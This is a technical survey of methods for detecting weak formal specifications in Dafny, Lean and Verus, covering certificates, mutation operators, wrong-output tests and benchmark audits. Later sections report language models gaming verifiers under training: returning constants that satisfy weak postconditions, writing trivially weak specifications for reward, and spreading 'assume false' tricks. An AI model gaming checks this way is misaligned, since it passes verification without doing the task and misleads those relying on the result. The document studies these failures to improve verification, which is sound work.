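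1. Running the precondition as a check on x₀ shows that P(x₀) is true.
2. Dafny has verified both programs, so Q(x₀, M(x₀)) and Q(x₀, M′(x₀)) are true, and both outputs lie in A(x₀).
3. Running both programs shows that M(x₀) ≠ M′(x₀), so A(x₀) has at least two members.

The proof doesn't show which output is wrong, or that either of them is. Two programs that choose different shortest routes on the road map would also yield a valid certificate. A person still has to act as the oracle, but only has to judge one input and two outputs, which takes a few seconds for the ladder.

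Finding the input can be harder than finding the mutant. If a method requires a list of positive, strictly increasing numbers, a tool that draws lists at random will discard nearly all of them. DafnyCert compiles the programs to Python and draws inputs with Hypothesis, a library for property-based testing, aiming for 200 valid inputs per method. When it recognises a common kind of precondition, such as a lower bound or a sorted list, it builds inputs to meet it. This raised the number of methods with at least one valid input from 3,432 to 3,771, out of 3,910.

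### A certificate of strength

DafnyCert looks for a mutant only after it has tried to prove that the specification allows no other output. The idea for this proof comes from VeriEquivBench, where Zeng and colleagues wanted to score specifications written by language models without a correct specification for comparison. Their equivalence check takes an arbitrary value, assumes that it satisfies the postcondition, calls the program, and uses Dafny to try to prove that the program's output equals that value. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one output.

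One example is a function that should return the larger of a and b, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least a. For a = 3 and b = 2, the arbitrary value could be 7 while the program returns 3. The postcondition allows both values, so the proof correctly fails.

But the proof can also fail for a strong specification. Silva and colleagues give the example of a method that squares every element of an array. Its specification fixes the length and every element of the new array, so only one result is possible. The check fails anyway because Dafny can't infer that the arbitrary array existed before the call, so it drops the check's assumptions about that array's contents.

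Zeng and colleagues seem to have misread one such failure. A method in Dafny-Synthesis swaps the first and last elements of an array, and its specification determines the final value of every element. They called the specification ambiguous because it doesn't say the length stays the same, and it passed their check once they added that clause. But a Dafny array can never change length, so the clause excludes nothing. It probably helped only by giving the check the arbitrary array's length. They report that 43 per cent of the programs in DafnyBench pass the check, which is best read as a minimum for the share with strong specifications.

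DafnyCert's version calls the method twice instead. In outline:

```
method Check(x1: Input, x2: Input) returns (y1: Output, y2: Output)
  requires P(x1) && P(x2) && x1 == x2
  ensures y1 == y2
{
  y1 := M(x1);
  y2 := M(x2);
}
```

This can fail to verify even if M is deterministic, because Dafny uses only M's postcondition, not its body, when it verifies a call to M. As far as the proof is concerned, y1 and y2 could be any two members of A(x). Proving them equal therefore shows that A(x) has at most one member. It also has at least one, because Dafny has verified M and so M(x) is in the set. If some input meets the precondition, the specification is strong.

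Dafny sometimes needs hints to complete the proof. For example, one method in the dataset returns the sums of neighbouring elements, so that [1, 4, 2] becomes [5, 6]. Dafny can prove that the two results have the same length and agree at every position, but it needs a few lines of hints to prove that they are the same sequence. Both results come from real calls, so they keep the background facts that the arbitrary array lacked. DafnyCert proved 515 specifications strong on its own, and VeriEquivBench's check proved 453.

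### What the validator checks

A tool, a person or a language model can write a certificate, which DafnyCert's validator then accepts or rejects. The validator has to rule out several ways of cheating.

Whoever writes the certificate may fill in only the marked gaps in a template. In a certificate of weakness, the gaps hold the body of the other program and the input, while in a certificate of strength they hold proof hints. The validator regenerates the template from the benchmark file and compares everything outside the gaps byte for byte, so nobody can loosen the postcondition. It also rejects any gap that contains an assumption or a lemma without a proof, because Dafny accepts both without checking them, and a program that assumes "false" verifies against any specification.

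For a certificate of weakness, the validator makes sure that both programs receive the same input in separate storage. If they shared an array and the original program changed it, the mutant would start from different data. Dafny then verifies both programs and runs them, testing the precondition and comparing the outputs. For a certificate of strength, Dafny verifies the method and the double call. The validator then adds the claim "false" at the end and verifies again. If Dafny can prove it, the preconditions contradict each other and the specification is vacuous. Dafny may fail to detect a contradiction, so a certificate of strength still assumes that some input meets the precondition. A certificate of weakness doesn't need this assumption because it contains such an input.

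*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2026) points out that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that both have had bugs that made them unsound. A certificate of strength relies only on the verifier, while a certificate of weakness also relies on the compiler. But a reader can often confirm weakness without either tool, for example by seeing that 0 satisfies "not negative".

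In the experiments of *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one language model agent writes a Dafny specification of some eligibility rules and another writes the program. The program can satisfy the postcondition by calling the specification's own predicate for the rules, a shortcut that no mutation operator takes. Dafny accepts this, but the result no longer shows that the two agents understood the rules in the same way. The researchers search for such calls and remove the affected cases from their main result. They also run a mutation check and flag any specification that doesn't distinguish the mutants.

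### Replacing the whole body

MutDafny's 40 operators mostly make small, local changes. To see what they miss, two of DafnyCert's authors went through the Dafny-Synthesis methods for which no mutant had survived, looked for behaviour that the specification left open, and designed operators to change that behaviour. They added nine:

| What the specification leaves open | What the new operators do |
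|---|---|
| The contents of a collection | Set its first or last element to a default; copy in another collection; fill it with default values |
| The order of a collection | Swap its first two elements; swap the two parts of a concatenation |
| The exact value of a number | Add 1; subtract 1; use the length of a collection instead |
| Nearly everything | Replace the whole body with default values |

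The operator in the last row, which produced the ladder program, replaces the method's code with assignments of a default value, such as 0, to each output. To measure what each operator contributes, Silva and colleagues ran all 49 on the selection set, a random sample of 491 VeriEquivBench methods, of which 431 had weak specifications. The default-value operator generated only 0.6 per cent of the mutants, but it showed that 296 of the weak specifications (68.7 per cent) accept a program that only sets its outputs to default values.

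It succeeds partly because its programs are easy to verify. An edit inside a loop can break a proof hint, as with FAST, but a program that only assigns constants has no loop and needs no hints.

The way the benchmark was built probably also contributed to its weak specifications. Zeng and colleagues first had Claude write a detailed specification for each problem, but few of these came with a program that passed the verifier. They then had it write Dafny programs that did verify, with looser specifications. Clauses such as "the result is not negative" survive this process. Most of the gaps were narrower in the large systems that specialists had specified by hand. For example, the seven-line change to IronFleet's server verified only with nearly all of the server's code still in place.

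Dafny has to verify every mutant, which makes up most of the running time, so Silva and colleagues looked for a cheaper set of operators. Let C(o) be the number of mutants that operator o generates, and let z(o) be 1 if they keep the operator and 0 if they drop it. They minimised the total cost

Σ C(o) × z(o)

under the condition that the kept operators still expose a required share of the specifications that the full set exposes. Raising the required share gave these sets:

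| Operators kept | Share of all mutants | Weak specifications exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Default values only | 0.6% | 68.7% |
| Default values, and swapping the first two elements | 1.0% | 77.0% |
| Default values, and one MutDafny operator | 1.4% | 84.5% |
| 8 operators | 4.5% | 89.1% |
| 9 operators | 11.8% | 92.8% |
| 12 operators | 22.7% | 93.7% |
| All 49 operators | 100% | 93.7% |

On this sample, twelve operators expose every weak specification that the full set exposes, and two operators alone expose most of them. Because the researchers had chosen the twelve to fit the sample, they also tested them on the remaining VeriEquivBench methods, the transfer set, where the twelve exposed 91.6 per cent of 2,841 weak specifications. On the sample, with DafnyCert's normal limit of 300 seconds per method, the twelve operators found 402 witnesses and the full set found 381, because the full set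 more often ran out of time before it reached a useful mutant.

The new operators mainly save time. MutDafny's own 40 operators could expose all but ten of the 404 specifications that the full set exposed, but doing so took at least 52.5 per cent of all mutants. A selection that included new operators reached the same coverage with 8 per cent.

### What DafnyCert could and couldn't certify

DafnyCert automatically certified 3,570 of the dataset's 3,910 methods, or 91.3 per cent. It certified 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications and 515 of the 587 strong ones. The median time was 35 seconds for a certificate of weakness and 2.6 seconds for a certificate of strength.

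For 107 of the 268 weak specifications that it missed, it found no input that satisfied the preconditions. For another 145, it had valid inputs, but no surviving mutant behaved differently on any of them. In the other 16, either the input generator failed or MutDafny produced no mutants. The 72 strong specifications that it missed mostly needed proofs by induction, which Dafny rarely finds on its own. More time would probably not have helped, since Dafny typically stopped within seconds.

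Silva and colleagues completed four of the missing certificates by hand and gave the other 336 to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The validator eventually accepted a certificate for every one, 279 of them at the first attempt. The agent cost about $90 in total. Its certificates went through the same checks as all the others, so nobody had to trust the agent.

With certificates for every method, Silva and colleagues could also test signs of weakness that are easier to check. One rule calls a specification weak if any mutant survives. On 324 methods for which DafnyCert had found no certificate, this rule did little better than chance. Of the 72 strong specifications among them, 61 had a surviving mutant that behaved like the original, and 21 weak specifications had no survivors. The rule might do better on other methods, since these were the hard cases left over from the automatic search.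 Still, a surviving mutant is poor evidence of weakness without an input on which it behaves differently from the original.

*ProofPulse* (2026) describes a different kind of tool, which examines which parts of a program and its specification Dafny used in the proof. It is good at spotting unnecessary preconditions and vacuous proofs. It tests a specification's strength by checking whether the proof of the postcondition uses every line of the program, but a specification can pass this test and still allow other outputs. Silva and colleagues measured how well each tool's results correlated with the certified labels, where 0 means chance and 1 means no mistakes. ProofPulse scored 0.49, VeriEquivBench's check 0.66 and DafnyCert 0.90.

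All these rates come from short, self-contained methods in benchmark exercises. Silva and colleagues left out 2,880 other methods, 2,612 of them because Dafny couldn't verify the original program. DafnyCert covers only deterministic methods and creates each mutant by applying one operator once to one method. The s2n gap that appeared only when FAST made two changes together would be hard to find with such single changes.

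### Exact specifications of the wrong thing

A certificate of strength doesn't show that the single allowed output is the intended one. Zeng and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked language models to write both a program and its specification. GPT-5's pairs passed the equivalence check for 2.65 per cent of a set of new problems, a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved. But many of its passing programs were simplified versions that didn't solve the problem, and they passed because their specifications described them exactly.

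In one example, the task was to count the ways of arranging N players in a knockout tournament. The model's program returns 2^(N−1), and its specification requires exactly that number, so no mutant with a different output could verify against it. Both are wrong, because 2^(N−1) is the number of ways the matches can turn out in a fixed bracket, where each of the N − 1 matches has two possible winners. For four players the formula gives 8, but there are 24 ways to put them in four places, or three if only the pairings matter. The wrong program still passed 85 per cent of the unit tests that a model had written for the task.

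To catch such cases, Zeng and colleagues have Grok 4 translate the specification back into ordinary language, then have Claude compare the result with the original task. Claude correctly gave the tournament pair a low score, 5 out of 100, but the explanation printed with the score discusses a ski resort instead of the tournament.

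## Testing a specification with wrong outputs instead of wrong programs

DafnyCert's certificate of weakness contains a whole second program, but the proof that the specification is weak uses only that program's output for one input. A tester can therefore skip the program and instead choose an input, write down a wrong output for it, and check whether the specification accepts the pair. For the ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462 new rungs. A tester might propose 461, which the specification accepts because 461 is not negative. IronSpec's spec-testing proofs also work this way, with a person choosing each input and output. The method takes little work because nobody has to write a program and the verifier has no loops to check.

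### From a wrong output to a wrong program

Suppose that M is a correct program that satisfies the specification (P, Q). Suppose also that the input x₀ meets P, and that Q(x₀, y₀) is true for some wrong output y₀. Define a new program:

M′(x) = y₀ if x = x₀, and M(x) otherwise

M′ also satisfies the specification. On x₀ it returns y₀, which Q accepts. On every other allowed input it returns what M returns, and Q accepts that because M satisfies the specification. In Dafny, M′ looks like this:

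```
method Patched(x: Input) returns (y: Output)
  requires P(x)
  ensures Q(x, y)
{
  if x == x0 { y := y0; } else { y := M(x); }
}
```

Conversely, if a wrong program satisfies the specification and gives a wrong output on x₀, then the specification accepts that wrong output. So for a function that only takes an input and returns an output, searching for wrong outputs and searching for wrong programs can in principle expose flaws in exactly the same specifications.

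The two methods' results are not equally persuasive. A developer may find M′ contrived because it misbehaves on only one input, but a program that adds no rungs to any ladder is hard to dismiss. It is often worth checking whether the specification accepts the same wrong output, or the same kind of mistake, on other inputs.

The construction needs a program M that satisfies the specification. If the specification is infeasible, no such program exists, so an accepted wrong output doesn't lead to a wrong program (though the specification still needs repair). M′ must also be able to check whether x equals x₀, which a program can't do in general if its input is a function. And the verifier may need hints to prove Q(x₀, y₀).

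### Where the shortcut fails

Side effects are the simplest problem. A tester who looks only at return values will miss any unwanted change to memory. Silva and colleagues avoid this by treating memory that the program can change as part of its output, but that doesn't help with effects that the specification can't describe, such as a message sent over a network.

Shared state causes a similar problem on the input side, because x₀ has to include everything the function reads. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) describes a case from AutoCLRS, a library of textbook algorithms that AI agents wrote and verified. Its hash table has a fixed size, so inserting a key can fail, and the insertion function returns true on success and false on failure. The specification stated precisely what a successful insertion does and required a failed one to leave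 the table unchanged. But it did not restrict when an insertion could fail, so a function that always returned false without changing the table would have satisfied it.

A tester could expose this by writing down an input that includes an empty table and an output with "false" and the same empty table. Swamy and Lahiri's agents instead wrote a short sequence of calls that creates a table with three slots, inserts the key 0 and searches for it. The specification guaranteed that the search would find the key if the insertion succeeded, but it did not guarantee that the insertion would succeed. Such tests revealed notable gaps for 8 of the library's 52 algorithms. Swamy and Lahiri warn that tests this small may have missed gaps in the other 44.

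The construction of M′ may also fail if other threads can change memory while the function runs, because the state that M′ compared with x₀ may have changed by the time M′ returns y₀.

Under partial correctness, a program that never finishes satisfies every specification. Testing outputs can't reveal this, because such a program has no output to test. The construction of M′ still works under total correctness, because M′ only adds a comparison to M and so terminates whenever M does.

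For interactive programs, a specification can accept a wrong output without accepting any program that produces it. A server has to send its first reply before it receives the client's later requests. An odd specification might allow that reply to be either "wait" or a correct prediction of the client's second request. A server that always begins with "wait" satisfies it. The specification also accepts a conversation in which the server begins with "goodbye" and the client's second request happens to be "goodbye". But a server that begins this way violates the specification whenever the second request is anything else. To avoid this, M′ would need to determine at its first reply whether the whole conversation will match x₀.

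### Mutated outputs in Dafny

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) introduced the method for Dafny and similar languages. Earlier work scored specifications by running them on the outputs of faulty programs, which somebody had to produce. That approach doesn't carry over directly to Dafny, because Dafny specifications can contain clauses that a computer can't execute, such as a statement about all integers. Lahiri's tool needs only a specification and some tests, each pairing an input with its correct output.

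The tool replaces the body of the method with code that assumes the test's input and assigns the test's output. If Dafny verifies this code, the specification accepts the correct output. The tool then repeats the check with up to five slightly altered, wrong outputs for each test. To make them, it flips Booleans, adds or subtracts a number between 1 and 10, changes or appends a character in a string, and drops or inserts an element in an array. The specification's score is the share of wrong outputs for which verification fails.

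Lahiri tried this on a dataset of Dafny specifications that includes the one for shared elements, which reviewers had labelled strong. In its first test, the arrays are [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], and the expected result is [4, 5]. The specification rejects [6], because 6 is not in both arrays, but it accepts [4] and [5], each of which omits a shared element. Its score of 0.6 depends on which wrong outputs the tool tried, so it doesn't mean that the specification rejects 60 per cent of all wrong outputs. The tool drops only one element at a time, so it would not have tried the empty list here, but the accepted output [4] reveals the same missing clause.

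At least two more specifications labelled strong turned out to be too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so any sufficiently large number satisfied it. The other, for removing one array's elements from another, allowed the result to leave out elements that should have stayed. The scores for most of the other specifications agreed with the human labels, with strong ones above 0.66 and weak ones below.

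Mistakes in the tests also made three specifications labelled strong appear to reject correct outputs. The tests had been miscopied, and one gave the cube of 5 as 25. Testing a specification with outputs depends on a correct oracle, as does testing it with programs.

A failed verification is ambiguous, as with IronSpec's spec-testing proofs, because Dafny may not have found the proof. Lahiri argues that this is unlikely here, because the tool has already verified the correct output and the two checks differ only in one value. Still, a wrong output that verifies is much firmer evidence than one that doesn't, so the score may be too generous. *Spec-Harness* (2026) is stricter and counts a wrong output as rejected only if the verifier proves that the postcondition excludes it.

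Dafny's difficulty with concrete values is also part of the reason Lahiri could check only 64 of the 153 specifications. The tool's simple parser could not handle some of the rest, and others needed proofs that are laborious for a verifier. To confirm from the definition that 97 is prime, for example, Dafny has to check every smaller number as a possible divisor.

*SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model instead of random changes to generate wrong outputs, targeting boundary cases and off-by-one errors that a weak specification might accept. It then trains a model to write better specifications, using the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects as a reward.

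### Random testing in Lean

Proving things about individual outputs is slower in Lean, where less of the work is automatic. In the Proofs and Intuitions post on property-based testing, Feng and Sergey (2026) estimate that a budget that covers dozens of small proof-oriented tests in Dafny barely covers three or four in Lean. They therefore gave up on proving that a specification rejects wrong outputs and looked for counterexamples instead. For a test with input i and intended output o, they check three things:

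1. The input i meets the precondition.
2. The postcondition accepts o.
3. The postcondition accepts no other output.

The third check covers infinitely many outputs, so a program can't confirm it by trying them all, but a single accepted alternative refutes it. Lean's testing library, Plausible, generates alternatives at random and evaluates the postcondition on each. Feng and Sergey's first example is a sorting specification that requires the result to be ascending and to contain every element of the input, but allows extra elements. When the input is the empty list, Plausible soon finds that the output [0] passes.

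Random outputs rarely expose a flaw in a specification when the correct output must follow a fixed format. One task in CLEVER, a benchmark of Lean specifications, is to write a number in binary with "db" at both ends, so that 0 becomes "db0db". A random string almost never begins and ends with "db". Feng and Sergey therefore also make small changes to the intended output, much as Lahiri did, which produced "db/db", a wrong output that the specification accepts. The specification turns each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code of "/" is one lower, but Lean's natural numbers can't go below zero, so the subtraction gives 0 and "/" is read as the digit 0.

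Another benchmark, VERINA, includes a function that should return the last position of an element in a sorted array, or −1 if the element is absent. The postcondition has one clause for results of 0 or more and another for −1, but it doesn't restrict results below −1. For an empty array, the intended output is −1, but −2 also passes. This wrong output leads directly to a trivial wrong program, because a function that always returns −2 satisfies the whole specification. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the length of the array fixes this.

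Feng and Sergey flagged 13 of the 188 specifications they tested from VERINA (7 per cent) and 18 of the 104 from CLEVER that they could convert into a testable form (17 per cent), or about 10 per cent overall. Not all of the faults were loose specifications. The related research paper, *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026), lists one of the CLEVER cases as a bug in the reference implementation and another as a possibly incorrect specification. The VERINA team acknowledged the reports and fixed nearly all of the faults, and the CLEVER team acknowledged all 18.

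The paper also compares testing with proof. The researchers had a language model write a new specification for each VERINA task, then used Aristotle, an AI system that searches for Lean proofs, to establish whether it was equivalent to the benchmark's own. Where it wasn't, they inspected both by hand. The proof search took about eight hours and helped bring the number of faults found in VERINA to 16. Testing had already found 13 of these in nine minutes on a laptop. Testing was much faster at finding faults, but this comparison slightly undervalues proof as a way to rule them out, since an equivalence proof covers every input and a test covers only one.

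The third check works only when the task has one right answer. Feng and Sergey's example is the partitioning step in quicksort, which moves small elements to one side and large ones to the other. The order within each side doesn't matter, so a good specification accepts many outputs and the check wrongly flags it. They suggest replacing "no other output" with "no output that isn't equivalent to this one", where the user defines what counts as equivalent.

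Insisting on a single output can also make specifications too strict. In two of the specifications that Feng and colleagues generated, the language model had added requirements that weren't in the task so that only one output was possible. Three more were wrong in edge cases that the tests didn't cover, so they rejected some correct outputs.

### Wrong outputs from programming contests

Small changes to a correct answer mostly produce answers that are nearly right. People make other kinds of mistake too, and programming contests record them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 581 tasks from the contest site Codeforces. For each task, an AI agent reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus.

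The wrong outputs come from Codeforces hacks, in which a contestant submits an input designed to break another contestant's program after it has passed the official tests. If the input is valid and the site's checker rejects the program's output, the researchers keep the input and output as a pair that the postcondition should reject. Half of the tasks have at least 29 such pairs, and every task has at least five. The researchers use hacks with invalid inputs to test the precondition.

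The evaluator first has Verus try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each case. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. This usually gives a definite answer where Lahiri's method gives only a strong hint. However, agents must write specifications the translator can handle, so they have to replace a statement about "all integers" with one about a limited range.

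One task gives two numbers, l and r, and requires the integers from l to r to be split into pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that checks that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. This is necessary, since two even numbers share the factor 2, but it is not enough. Two contestants had shown that some programs were wrong by testing them on the range from 3 to 6. Those programs paired 4 with 5 and 3 with 6. The postcondition accepts this output because 3 is odd, although 3 and 6 share the factor 3.

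A simple program makes the same mistake systematically by pairing the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. The problem guarantees that r − l is odd, so l + r is odd too, and every pair adds up to l + r. One number in each pair is therefore odd, and the program satisfies the postcondition for every valid range. For the range from 3 to 6, it gives the pairs in the hacks. A correct program is just as short. It can pair neighbours, because consecutive integers always have a greatest common divisor of 1.

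In another task, the agent has to specify the choice of four sticks that form a rectangle as close as possible to a square. GPT-5.3-Codex left out the requirement to be close to a square, so any rectangle made from the available sticks would pass. Kimi K2.6 required only that the four sticks form two pairs of equal length, and didn't check that they were among the available sticks.

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model's specification passed. The middle column counts only cases that the specification should accept, and the last column also counts cases it should reject.

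| Model | Accepts everything it should | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The gap between the columns is largest for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted every valid case but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The three open models at the bottom often failed earlier because their specifications didn't compile. Each agent had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task.

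GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote faulty specifications for problems it could solve. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 tasks that have only one right output for each input and for which the model had written a faulty specification. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. The model also missed faults in its own specifications, approving 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

A specification that passes such tests can still have gaps. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,716 files containing Verus specifications and proofs that language models wrote for the programs in 762 tasks. One specification, for returning a shortest list from a collection, fixes the length of the result but doesn't require the result to be in the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the specification accepts [9].

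Tests with concrete inputs and outputs rejected 23.6 per cent of the files that Verus had verified. Of those that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent equivalent to the benchmark's reference specification. Some of the rest may be loose specifications that the tests missed, but others may be equivalent in ways that Verus couldn't prove, or stricter than the reference. In 84.1 per cent of all the verified files that the comparison flagged, Verus failed to prove that the generated specification allows everything the reference does, which suggests that the specification is too strict or the reference too loose.

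The references were sometimes at fault. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious ones and judged 36 to be probably defective. They repaired one by adding a missing guarantee, and 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison with it then proved equivalent to the repaired version.

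## Language models asked to write trivial programs

A wrong output from a programming contest reflects a mistake someone made while trying to solve the task. A language model can also skip the task and write the shortest program that verifies. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes an accidental example. Tan trained a model to write verified Dafny programs by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted one. On tasks with weak specifications, the model learned to return constants.

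### Rewarding any program that verifies

Tan started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a collection of formal specifications for which a model has to write verified code. A language model had produced the specifications in these tasks by translating programming exercises into Dafny. Tan trained the model on 618 tasks and held back 265 to measure progress.

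The model wrote eight programs for each training task. A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the precondition or postcondition, assumed "false" or switched the verifier off. Training then made the better programs among the eight more likely and the worse ones less likely. For a program with reward r, the size of the push was

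(r − average of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

A task therefore teaches the model nothing if all eight programs earn the same reward. Suppose for simplicity that a program either passes or fails, and that each attempt passes with probability p. The eight rewards then differ with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This favours loopholes, because a model finds them by chance more often than it finds real solutions. If one attempt in twenty returns a constant that happens to verify, about 34 per cent of the groups contain both passing and failing attempts to learn from, compared with 0.8 per cent if a harder task needs a real algorithm that the model finds once in a thousand attempts.

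The average reward on the held-back tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. A program could receive 0.1 without verifying, so between 53 and 58 per cent of the programs must have verified at the peak. To see how the model did it, Tan read its programs for five held-back tasks, the only ones the training run had logged at each checkpoint. The verified programs were often very short, and the model's answers changed less and less as training went on.

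One of the five tasks was called Cowbell Packing. With some names changed, the specification and the model's program look like this:

```
method CowbellPacking(n: int, k: int, bells: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, bells)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The only postcondition is that the result is not negative, as in DafnyCert's ladder example, so Dafny accepts a program that always returns 0. None of Tan's safeguards stops this program, because it doesn't change the specification or add assumptions. It also counts as a "strict success" under the thesis's definition, which requires only that a program verify, preserve the specification and avoid commands that disable the verifier.

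Another task, Farm-area, had a different fault. Without its precondition and a redundant clause, it looks like this:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int { a * b - a - b + 1 }

method FarmArea(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  r := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

The formula equals (a − 1) × (b − 1), the area left when a farm loses a strip of width 1 in each direction. The specification includes a helper function that computes the answer, and the model called it. Tan lists both cases as specification hacking, but only the cowbell specification is too weak. The farm program returns the specified area for every allowed farm, so someone who needed this function could use it as it is. The fault is in the exercise, which was supposed to teach the model to work out a solution. A search for wrong programs would not detect this fault, since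 no wrong program satisfies the farm specification.

The two tasks also need different remedies. The cowbell task needs another postcondition. In the farm task, the author could mark the helper as "ghost", so that Dafny proofs and specifications may use it but running code may not. A model could still copy the formula, so a more thorough remedy is to describe the answer without computing it, as a sorting specification does when it requires the output to be an ascending permutation of the input.

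Five tasks are too few to show how often either fault occurred, but Tan's next step gives a rough indication. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Tan then removed the tasks with poor scores, which left 196 of the 677 translated exercises (29 per cent) and 953 of the 1,657 tasks from other sources (58 per cent). Some of the removed tasks were merely too easy, so the share with weak specifications is probably smaller than these figures suggest. When Tan repeated the training on the remaining tasks, the held-back reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

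### Weak specifications without a fixed target

Tan's model could not change the specifications, but the model in *Re:Form* (2025) receives a finished program and writes the specification itself. At first it was rewarded whenever Dafny confirmed that the program met the specification, and it learned to write specifications so weak that they passed trivially. *Re:Form* then added a reward that compares each new specification with a reference. Dafny has to prove that the new precondition allows every input the reference allows, and that the new postcondition is at least as strong as the reference's. This stops the model from being rewarded for trivially weak specifications, but it only works for programs that already have a good specification.

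Models also leave such gaps even when their training doesn't reward it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) audit their own system, in which several language model agents write specifications, programs and proofs. The system kept its specifications in a separate file, but some of the finished programs never referred to them. One of these programs returned 0, and its only postcondition was again that the result is not negative.

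They now check that at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function from the specification file. About 27 per cent of the components that Dafny had accepted in the audit failed this check. Some of those components may still be useful, because a postcondition can be good without mentioning anything in the specification file. The check also passes some bad postconditions. In one of their examples, the postcondition for finding the largest number in a list refers to a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which only requires a result of at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes both the check and the verifier, so scanning for names, though quick, can't replace an attempt to exploit the specification.

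### AlphaVerus and its exploit model

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had already asked a language model to make such attempts. They wanted examples of verified programs in Verus, which had fewer than ten public code repositories at the time, so they had Llama 3.1 70B translate programs from DafnyBench. In each round, the model wrote up to 256 translations of a program, and a search procedure tried to repair those that failed to verify. The successful translations became examples in the prompt for the next round, so later translations could copy the faults of a bad one even though the model itself never changed.

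A translation that loses half of its postcondition is easier to verify than a faithful one, so selecting for verified translations also selects for weak specifications. Aggarwal and colleagues added three filters:

- A set of text-matching rules rejects commands that make Verus accept anything, such as assuming "false", and trivial preconditions.
- A comparison model reads the Dafny original and the translation, and judges whether their specifications match.
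- An exploit model tries to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program.

The exploit model's prompt describes a trivial program as one to five lines long and usually returning a constant. One example in the prompt is a function that should compute a power of 2 but has the postcondition `result == result`. The model makes 32 attempts at each specification. If Verus accepts any of them, the system discards the translation and adds the successful attack to the examples for later rounds. The system collected 579 successful attacks and kept 247 translated programs.

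This procedure does not show that the trivial program is wrong. It treats a specification as flawed if a trivial program satisfies it, but for some tasks, such as doubling a number, the right program is a single line. Discarding an easy example does little harm when the aim is to collect good ones, but a false alarm would be more of a nuisance to someone testing a specification they intend to use.

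To test the filters, Aggarwal and colleagues ran the process without them on 100 DafnyBench programs. At first, one translation assumed "false". It became an example for the next round, and soon the model was assuming "false" in every program. A rule against assuming "false" is easy to add, but other tricks then appeared, including trivial specifications, small gaps in otherwise reasonable ones, and a debugging option that permits infinite loops. With that option, a program that never returns can pass, as under partial correctness.

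The experiment doesn't show how much the exploit model contributed, because it removed all three filters together and the text-matching rules alone would have stopped the most dramatic failure.

Some bad translations also got past the filters. One that Aggarwal and colleagues print as an example starts from a Dafny method that computes a sequence R. The sequence begins with R(0) = 0, and each later value depends on the one before:

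R(n) = R(n−1) − n if R(n−1) > n, and R(n−1) + n otherwise

The Verus translation drops this definition and requires the result to be n × (n + 1) / 2. The two agree up to n = 3, but for n = 4 the original gives 2 and the translation gives 10. The translated specification is wrong, but it is strong enough that no constant satisfies it, so an attacker who tries constants finds nothing. The comparison model should have detected the difference.

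*ExVerus* (2026), a system for repairing Verus proofs, uses the Dafny2Verus tasks, which appear to come from this collection. Many of the tasks still had preconditions or postconditions that were always true and made the programs trivial to verify. The researchers asked a language model to judge each task five times, took a majority vote, and kept 67 tasks.

### VeriScale's "lazy" programmer

*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses trivial programs to produce tests. It starts from *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, each with a description, a reference implementation, a reference specification and some tests. Models tested on it may have to write code, a specification or a proof.

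VERINA scores a specification by testing it on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Where Lean can't evaluate a condition directly, the evaluator searches at random for counterexamples. If that also fails, it reports "unknown". Ye and colleagues made the wrong outputs by slightly altering right ones, much as Lahiri did in Dafny.

Bai and colleagues argue that even badly flawed specifications reject most outputs made this way, so they look for wrong outputs that a specification has already accepted. They first collect more inputs by prompting GPT-5.3-Codex for 40 per task and varying these with a program, for example by adding 2 to a number or reversing a list. The reference precondition separates valid from invalid inputs, and the reference implementation supplies the right outputs.

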